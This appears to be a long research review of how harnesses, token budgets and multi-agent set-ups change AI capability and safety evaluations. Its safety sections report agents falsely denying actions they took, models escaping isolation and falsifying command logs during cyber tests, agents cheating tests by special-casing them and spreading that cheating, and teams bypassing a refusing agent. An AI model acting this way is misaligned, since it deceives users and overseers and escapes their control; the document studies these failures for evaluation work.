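Models seem to learn general guidance on how to work, such as what to try next or how to divide a job. When Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on ProgramBench, generic helper agents for roles such as architecture and testing lowered the scores of both models tested. Helpers written for that particular task, which studied the original program's behaviour and compared outputs, raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Such task-specific knowledge stays useful until models learn it in training.

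A part that compensates for a model's limitation can start to do harm once the limitation is gone. Compressing the history of the work lowered the two models' scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details they could have used. It also cut the text they read by 54% and 77%, so it might still be useful when money is short or the history no longer fits in the context window.

Doing without a harness can be expensive too. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiment, the single long session used about $12 of model time per run because it sent its growing history back to the model at every step. A harness that divided the work into shorter sessions used $2. Renting the hardware for a day cost more than either.

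A model can absorb a system's method more easily than the amount of computation the system uses. Gai and colleagues tried their tree of calls on QED-Nano, a small model trained intensively by its developers to write olympiad proofs. Trees of up to seven calls brought no clear gain, which would be expected if the model had already learned in training what those trees provide. A tree of 40 calls did help, but a full record of its work would have been more than five times the length of the context window they were considering for training.

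Running code, getting test results, setting permissions and limiting spending also remain outside the model. Barbaste and colleagues found that production harnesses differ from minimal ones mainly in safety controls, recovery from failures, cost management and ways to add extensions, which have little effect on benchmark scores. They also compared versions of the same harnesses three months apart and found that developers had been moving rules out of the prompt and into configuration. A better model may follow a written rule more reliably, but a harness that denies permission to delete files doesn't rely on the model to follow a rule against deleting them.

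## How does capability change with the compute a system may spend?

Someone who has chosen a model and a harness still has to set a token budget, the most text the system may read and write on one task. When the budget runs out, the run stops and the task usually counts as a failure. The score then doesn't show whether the system was unable to do the task or was only halfway through it.

Many scores are published without the token limit used. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked 61 sources, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no limit. Most of the researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has done much of the research on how compute budgets change results.

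### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models in one simple harness on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each task ten times, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a run's history grew too long, the harness replaced older steps with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the harness stopped it if it kept repeating the same one. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. In the other half, it was told only that the harness had saved the answer.

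For each run, they recorded how many tokens the system had used when it first answered correctly. A capability curve plots the share of runs that had succeeded against the number of tokens used. The table shows how much the average curve rose at budgets above what evaluators usually allow. Some of the budget ranges are much wider than others, so the last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in budget.

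| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
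| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above the usual level would improve performance on software tasks very little. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but not for TerminalBench, where scores rose 1.3 points with a budget only 37% larger and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the sample had only 12 problems.

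AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* gives a larger figure for the two software benchmarks, a gain of about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens, and about 22% for mathematics and academic questions. The post doesn't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points, but they are almost certainly relative. The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were both under 12 points, and FrontierMath's rise from about 51% to 62.5% is a relative gain of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, it equals about 13 points, since both software benchmarks ended near 66%.

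### How to read a capability curve

If a curve is still rising at the cut-off, the score there is a lower bound on what the system can achieve with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in budget over the last doubling. In their analysis of earlier AISI data on 71 short hacking tasks, none of the ten models' scores had levelled off by the limit of 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens.

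AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate on these tasks. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 5.4 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens.

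A flat curve is harder to interpret. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. But the harness stopped at least 99.5% of runs for repeating an answer, so hardly any came near the 10 million tokens allowed. The models also had no tools, so they couldn't look anything up. These models soon ran out of new answers in this harness, but the result doesn't show that more work on a medical question is useless.

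Performance can also level off with more compute either because a model gets stuck or because it has nearly finished the task. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on this task in seven models released up to February 2026. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, two of five models did level off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it got stuck and the much stronger Mythos Preview because it had completed most of the steps.

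METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents, points out that cutting a long run short differs from starting a run with a small budget. A system told it has only a million tokens may work differently, so the low end of a curve taken from long runs can understate what the system could do with a small budget.

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The results on Humanity's Last Exam support this, since the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 when they weren't. Feedback made no clear difference to final success on FrontierMath or TerminalBench, perhaps because the models could already run code there. Still, the 8.3-point gain came without tools or feedback, so checking can't be the whole explanation.

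The 8.3 figure is also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A system with a budget of 10 million tokens can make one long attempt at a task or ten attempts of a million tokens each. In a long attempt it can build on earlier work and repair mistakes, while with several short ones it can start over each time. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

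| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Budget above which ten did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Splitting a compute budget helps only if each part is large enough to complete the task. An exam answer takes few tokens, but a software repair may use a million before the first useful edit. The newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when their budget was split.

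Part of the HealthBench gain may come from grading errors. A language model graded the answers, and its scores differed from those of stronger graders with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as success. Taking the best of ten attempts favours errors that raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions, which would be true if the scores were averaged. If the ten errors were independent, the highest would average about 0.37. The real effect is probably smaller, since the errors tend to cluster on particular questions.

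A system that makes several attempts at a task must also identify the right answer among them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that performance plateaued as attempts grew longer, and that the models' poor ability to choose between parallel attempts limited the gains from making more of them.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long runs with fresh starts using Elo ratings, the chess ranking system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one group has ten times as many independent attempts as another, the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to be in the larger group, so repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. Several of the four agent systems tested gained more than that at first. By the largest budgets, near 100 million tokens, all four were gaining less. They were still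 improving, but the extra tokens would have helped more if spent on fresh attempts, provided that something could pick out the best result.

### Budgets and the pace of progress

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures progress in hacking by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of expert work, that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate used a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and was made before the newest models arrived.

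A fixed token limit can hide progress because longer tasks tend to need more tokens. Suppose every task takes a million tokens per hour of human work, and three successive models could handle tasks of one, two and four hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the third model's measured horizon would be at most 2.5 hours, so the doubling from two to four hours would look like a rise of at most 25%.

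In its July post, AISI reported that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the frontier time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. The difference between 40 to 50 days and the earlier 4.7 months should not be attributed entirely to the budget, because the two estimates also cover different models.

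The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. AISI also reported in May that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million limit, because the models succeeded so often. The July estimates use a statistical penalty, which can keep such estimates finite, so the 14-hour figure may depend heavily on the penalty's strength.

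The 2-hour figure is also puzzling because in May, GPT-5.5 had solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. The limit evidently doesn't rule out all long tasks, and failures on shorter ones must have lowered the estimate.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put the 50% time horizon of the best models at about three hours with 2 million tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. But the reruns also gave the model a second try, which would have produced some extra successes even without the larger budget.

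### Longer tasks or more compute for the same task

An AI system's cost per task can rise because it takes on longer tasks or because it spends more on tasks of the same length. If a system spends $5 on a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor spends $10 on a two-hour task, the cost per hour of human work hasn't changed. If the successor spends $10 on the same one-hour task, that cost has doubled, and repeated increases of this kind would eventually make the system more expensive than a person.

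For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a human would take, and found that tokens grow as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens, so the tokens per human hour stay level or fall. AISI also gives a rough guide in which token use grows faster, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. By that guide, going from an hour to a 40-hour week multiplies the tokens by about 1,000 and the tokens per hour by about 25. The fitted power is probably the better guide, though AISI has not yet published the full analysis.

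Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argued that the hourly cost of AI agents is rising. Using a METR chart of time horizon against spending, he divided the cost at each point by the time horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. OpenAI's older o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

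These figures are probably too high. Ord notes that METR estimated the prices of these OpenAI models from those of o1, an earlier model. Dividing the spending limit by a two-hour horizon also overstates what a two-hour task costs. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, and success on eight-hour tasks helps to raise it, so the limit has to be large enough for those longer tasks.

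With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs with Irregular cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, 14 hours of human work would cost $1,680. The comparison is loose because the runs used earlier models than the 14-hour estimate did, but the price difference leaves a lot of room for higher prices and failed attempts.

People can still be more cost-effective than agents on open-ended work, where there is always more to improve. METR (2026) tested agents on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It defined the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than people only on smaller budgets. Human labour cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, and the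 agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a token budget would have covered only a small part of the spending.

### What a curve can attribute to the model

When the same model solves more tasks with a larger budget, only the budget has changed, so the gain should be attributed to the system. A gap between two models at the same budget and in the same harness is better evidence of a difference between the models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed this way, and used fewer tokens on four of them. Much of the gain from extra compute therefore depends on the model's training. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks.

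Using more tokens doesn't necessarily make up for a weaker model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit layout benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million.

The harness still affects how far each curve can rise. AISI's long runs relied on software that summarised earlier work so that the model could keep going, and a poor summary could stall a model that was capable of finishing. AISI and Irregular acknowledge that they can't measure the separate contributions of harness and model. Doing so would require testing several models with each of several harnesses, and McFadyen and colleagues used only one harness for their main experiment.

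## Do a model's safety test results hold for systems built on it?

A safety test can measure an AI's capability, meaning what it is able to do, or its propensity, meaning how often it does something harmful when it could have done otherwise. A harness can change either. In the late-fee example, a model called once can't delete a failing test because it has no access to the files. Inside the harness it can, and whether it does may depend on its instructions and on what other agents have done. A safety test of the bare model misses this new capability and can measure the propensity only indirectly, by asking the model what it would do.

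Long runs add another difficulty, because a hundred steps that each look acceptable can still lead to a harmful result. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after safety incidents, and it advises evaluating models on runs of the same kind and length as those in real deployment.

### Small averages, large exceptions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence that safety scores carry over from model to system. Its main experiment analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected from six models. Each model answered the same questions in four configurations: a direct call, a ReAct loop, a harness in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and a "map-reduce" harness. Map-reduce has the model split a question into parts, then answers each part in a separate call and merges the results. The questions tested for social bias, repetition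 of common misconceptions and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds), and for whether the models refused dangerous requests while answering harmless ones.

On average, 75.9% of answers were safe with a direct call, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the critic fall within the two-point margin that Gringras set in advance as too small to matter.

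Much of the map-reduce drop seems to come from the question format. Most questions were multiple choice, and the separate calls usually didn't include the answer options. On a sample of 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with a version of map-reduce that passed the options to every call. Passing the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, but none for Llama 4.

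A separate experiment with 4,400 responses held the format constant. Its harness gave the whole question to three calls and merged their answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100 both with and without this harness. On open-ended versions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. Changing the format made a much bigger difference. Models resisted sycophancy in 53.3% of open-ended answers and 33.7% of multiple-choice ones. Part of that gap may come from the marking, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

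However, these harnesses were very light. ReAct offered only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt itself, and it called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in about 24% of the runs with records. The rest were single calls with a different prompt, which makes the small change in scores unsurprising.

Gringras also reports that the type of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. Like the earlier shares of variance, these percentages depend on what the experiment included, and its benchmarks differed greatly in difficulty.

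Large effects in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often and Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often. The critic reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose passage contained the answer, probably because a critic looking for bias pushed the models towards "cannot be determined".

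A follow-up experiment supports that explanation. It kept the number of calls at four and changed only the review instructions. Mild instructions changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points for every model. Aggressive instructions lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2. A downstream developer could change a safety score considerably by rewriting a prompt inside the harness.

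### Banking rules in five harnesses

Gringras's models answered questions, while those in *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) served customers of a simulated bank and could process withdrawals, refund fees and transfer money. A 1,746-word manual set out rules that paraphrase European consumer and banking law. Four open-weight models each ran in five harnesses on the same 156 cases, for a total of 3,120 episodes. An episode counted as correct if the agent broke no rule and took every required action.

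The simplest harness was a tool loop with the whole manual in the prompt. A second made the agent search for the relevant rules, a third added a long customer history, and a fourth had another copy of the model review each action and message before it went through. The fifth was a pipeline that looked up the customer's details in advance and asked the model for a single decision. The table gives each model's lowest and highest scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

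| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 82.1% (75–87), rules by search | 93.6% (89–96), reviewer | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.6% (78–89), tool loop | 92.9% (88–96), reviewer | 8.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.7% (84–94), rules by search | 93.6% (89–96), pipeline | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.8% (82–92), rules by search or long history | 89.7% (84–94), reviewer | 1.9 |

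The harnesses again have similar average scores across the models, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But Qwen ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. The model accounts for 25% of the variance in the 20 scores, the harness for 33%, and interaction and noise for 42%, calculated in the same way as for the earlier grids.

It is unclear how much of that 42% is noise. Huyut's test for interaction gave p = 0.07, meaning that if every harness affected all four models equally, differences at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. For Qwen alone, the evidence that the harness matters is much stronger (p < 0.001). However, the 156 cases come from only 39 situations, each in two wordings and with or without pressure from the customer. The intervals treat all 156 as independent, so they are probably too narrow. The models were also of moderate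 size and ran with reasoning off.

The reviewer cut the share of episodes with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, and the agents didn't omit required actions more often. It didn't help agents apply the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, which they got right 66.7% of the time with or without it. The reviewer was a copy of the same model, so it probably made the same mistakes with dates. Ordinary code that counts the days would be a better check.

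In 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent took an action and then told the customer it hadn't. Typically it processed a late withdrawal and then replied that the deadline had passed. The customer's second message was scripted and assumed a refusal, which may have prompted some of these denials. An evaluator who read only the conversation would have marked these episodes as correct refusals.

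### A hundredfold difference in one tendency

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and other organisations' systems. OpenAI then built an evaluation of this behaviour. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reports that, in preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could be more than 100 times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in the research set-up.

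The figure applies only to that evaluation and doesn't measure how much safer products are than research systems in general. The harness and the prompt changed together, so it's unclear which of them mattered. If the behaviour occurred in 5% of research runs, a 100-fold reduction would bring it to 0.05%, which is still 500 cases in a million runs. The same weights in someone else's harness might not show the reduction.

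The incident also suggests that reading the log of actions may not be enough to catch false denials like those in the banking study. An independent investigation found that OpenAI's agents had shared ways of making the recorded commands differ from those they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications of this kind. An action log is reliable only if software outside the agents' control writes it.

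### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can differ from a single agent in both capability and propensity, even when every agent runs on the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared lone agents with teams on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the difference in ethics was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale, or 2.27 after excluding refusals.

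Refusals had less effect in teams. A lone agent's refusal would have ended the job, but when one consulting agent declined to take part, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to agents that were still participating.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams behave differently. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one of the two goals.

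A lone agent wrote the whole program, while in the team a project manager split it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the same model alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

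Stronger models did not make more dangerous teams on every task. On the second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would do on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely than lone agents to run the finished program on patient data, to notice that it missed cases, and to attempt a fix once they noticed. This was true even though a team got credit if any one of its nine agents did these things. Across the models, lone agents led by an average of 24 points, which shrank to 4 once a regression accounted for the three behaviours.

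That regression probably overstates slightly how much of the gap the three behaviours explain. A language model labelled the behaviours after being told how each program had performed, so its labels may partly reflect those results, although it was warned against this. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The attempted remedies also suggest that the way responsibility was divided is a cause. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did peer review or a group chat. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to about the level of a lone agent on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 teams still trailed by 8 points on the news task. All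 the models were Anthropic's, so the remedy may work differently with other companies' models.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a team can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that gave a total of 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that detected the test and returned its expected answer. The instructions forbade cheating. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

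Four of 60 agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record still cheated.

A test of a lone agent could have revealed some of this. The team instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that statement, 30 of 68 cheated. An evaluator can also show one agent a made-up team record, as Vaid did in several experiments, but the planted cheat has to be realistic. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

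However, measuring how far cheating spreads takes many agents working together. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the latest code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

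A low rate of cheating by lone agents is also less reassuring in a large team because the chance that at least one agent cheats grows with the number of agents, just as coverage grows with repeated attempts. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat about 69% of the time, and one accepted cheat may be enough to influence the rest.

### What a developer's report can support

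A developer's report can show that a dangerous capability exists. If a model carried out an attack in the developer's tests, a product with the same weights and similar tools probably could too, unless its safeguards prevented it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, as with any elicitation test, because even adding a second model might supply what was missing. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which combinations of individually safe models completed harmful tasks that neither model could reliably complete alone.

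Results on propensity apply more narrowly. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and sees no harmful act. If the runs are independent, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 runs would include no harmful act only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). That limit holds for the harness, prompt and kinds of task in the test. A downstream company that changes any of them can't assume the same limit. It also can't correct for the change using the average effect measured on other models, because a harness that makes one model safer can make another less safe.

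The developer's safety report is most useful to a company whose product closely resembles the tested configuration, if it describes that configuration in enough detail to compare. Otherwise it is more useful as a list of what to test again. Testers can rerun the developer's evaluations in the product's own harness, with its real instructions, and judge the agent by its actions instead of its messages. If the product is a team of agents, at least some tests have to run the whole team, because a good result for each agent doesn't show that any of them will check the finished work.

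## Can a system be made strong in one field alone?

Companies build harnesses for medicine, law and finance, usually around the same few general models. Society has some choice about which AI applications become good first if each harness raises performance only in its own field, but much less if most of its parts would work just as well elsewhere. Medical diagnosis is a good first case because Microsoft has tested a diagnostic harness with many different models.

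### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests it on simulated consultations built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the system orders a test the original doctors never ran, this model makes up a plausible result. A third model grades the final diagnosis, and a pricing program adds up what the tests would cost in the United States, plus $300 for each visit.

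Inside MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
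- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, commits to a diagnosis. When new findings come back, the panel debates again. In one version, a budget tracker estimates the cost of each order so that the panel can cancel it.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. When o3 worked with the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested a poison from inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and the system reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

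### How much the panel adds

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly, while physicians diagnosed 36% with reference materials and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The comparison excluded the specialist teams that would normally handle the hardest cases, and a simulation can't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital.

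Beating physicians doesn't show that the harness is worth much, because the model alone might beat them too. In the 2025 experiments, it did:

| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, without reference materials | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
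| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3, combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With no budget limit, MAI-DxO led the physicians by 62 points, and o3 alone accounted for about 59 of them. (The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, on which the AI systems tended to do slightly better than on the full set.) The panel added 3.3 points, or ten cases out of 304, which is not statistically significant. Combining several panels did bring a significant gain over a single run of o3, but running plain o3 several times might have produced some of it.

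The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across all the models was 11 points. The *Science* paper seems to show a similar pattern. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that orchestration added to it. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the system's gains were limited in the emergency cases. The benefit is therefore uneven even within medicine, perhaps because common conditions give the panel fewer chances to improve a diagnosis by pursuing an unlikely explanation.

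The panel's savings look more impressive than its accuracy. It cut o3's testing costs by 40% without a budget and by 69% with one. However, the prompt for o3 alone never mentioned cost and included an instruction to make sure to order enough tests, so adding a sentence about prices to that prompt might have achieved part of the saving.

Very little of this harness is specific to medicine. The knowledge of diseases is in the model's weights, and the panel mostly contributes a method of ranking the explanations, choosing the test that best separates them, looking for contrary evidence and watching the cost. A programmer could use almost the same instructions to find the cause of the late-fee bug. MAI-DxO as it stands is good only for diagnosis, but its design could probably be adapted to other fields quite easily.

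### When the harness contains the answer

A harness can be much more specialised than this if its builder writes the solution into it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, eight models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort, wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The harnesses had to answer questions from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Each builder had 195 sample questions with answers and could test its harness on them and revise it, but could not change the small model's weights.

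GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% with a plain prompt, and the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 61.9%. All 57 harnesses raised the small model's score, to 76.3% on average and 91.2% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 wrote. GPT-5.4-mini could beat GPT-5.4 without a harness from a stronger model, since the harnesses it wrote for itself averaged 68.1%.

The table shows the results with GPT-5.5's harnesses. The last column covers all the builders, but only the runs that recorded how they produced each answer.

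| Benchmark | What it asks | Small model alone | With GPT-5.5's harnesses | Share of questions answered by code or fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | What someone believes after a change they may not have seen | 50.3% | 100.0% | about 94% |
| Hi-ToM | What one person thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep | 56.9% | 80.3% | 51% |
| MMToM-QA | What someone wants or believes, judging by their actions | 41.2% | 84.2% | 44% |
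| MuMA-ToM | What several people want and believe about each other | 46.9% | 85.7% | 36% |

The gain was greatest on BigToM, where a simple rule answers most questions. Suppose Ana fills a jug with milk, and a colleague later replaces the milk with water. If Ana saw the swap, she believes the jug contains water, and if she didn't, she believes it contains milk. A program can search the story for the sentence about what Ana noticed and pick the matching option. Once the builder has found the rule, the program applies it the same way every time, while the small model working alone has to reason through each question and can make a mistake on any of them.

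On the other three benchmarks, the gains don't follow the share of work done by code. Hi-ToM has the second-highest share and the smallest gain. Code can track who was in the room when an object moved, but even with the eight best harnesses, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 99.9% on the simplest questions to 70% on the most deeply nested ones. Some harnesses did well with less code. One by Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 46% of the questions with code or rules and scored 87.0%.

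The low starting scores probably exaggerate how much the harnesses improved the model's reasoning about people. BigToM and MMToM-QA offer two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%. Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini scored no higher than that on one and lower on the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, also scored only 49% on BigToM, though it scored 98% on MuMA-ToM. These scores suggest that the models were misreading the questions or giving answers in the wrong form. For example, some questions ask for the least likely explanation instead of the most likely one, and harnesses with code to handle such wording scored 9 points higher on average.

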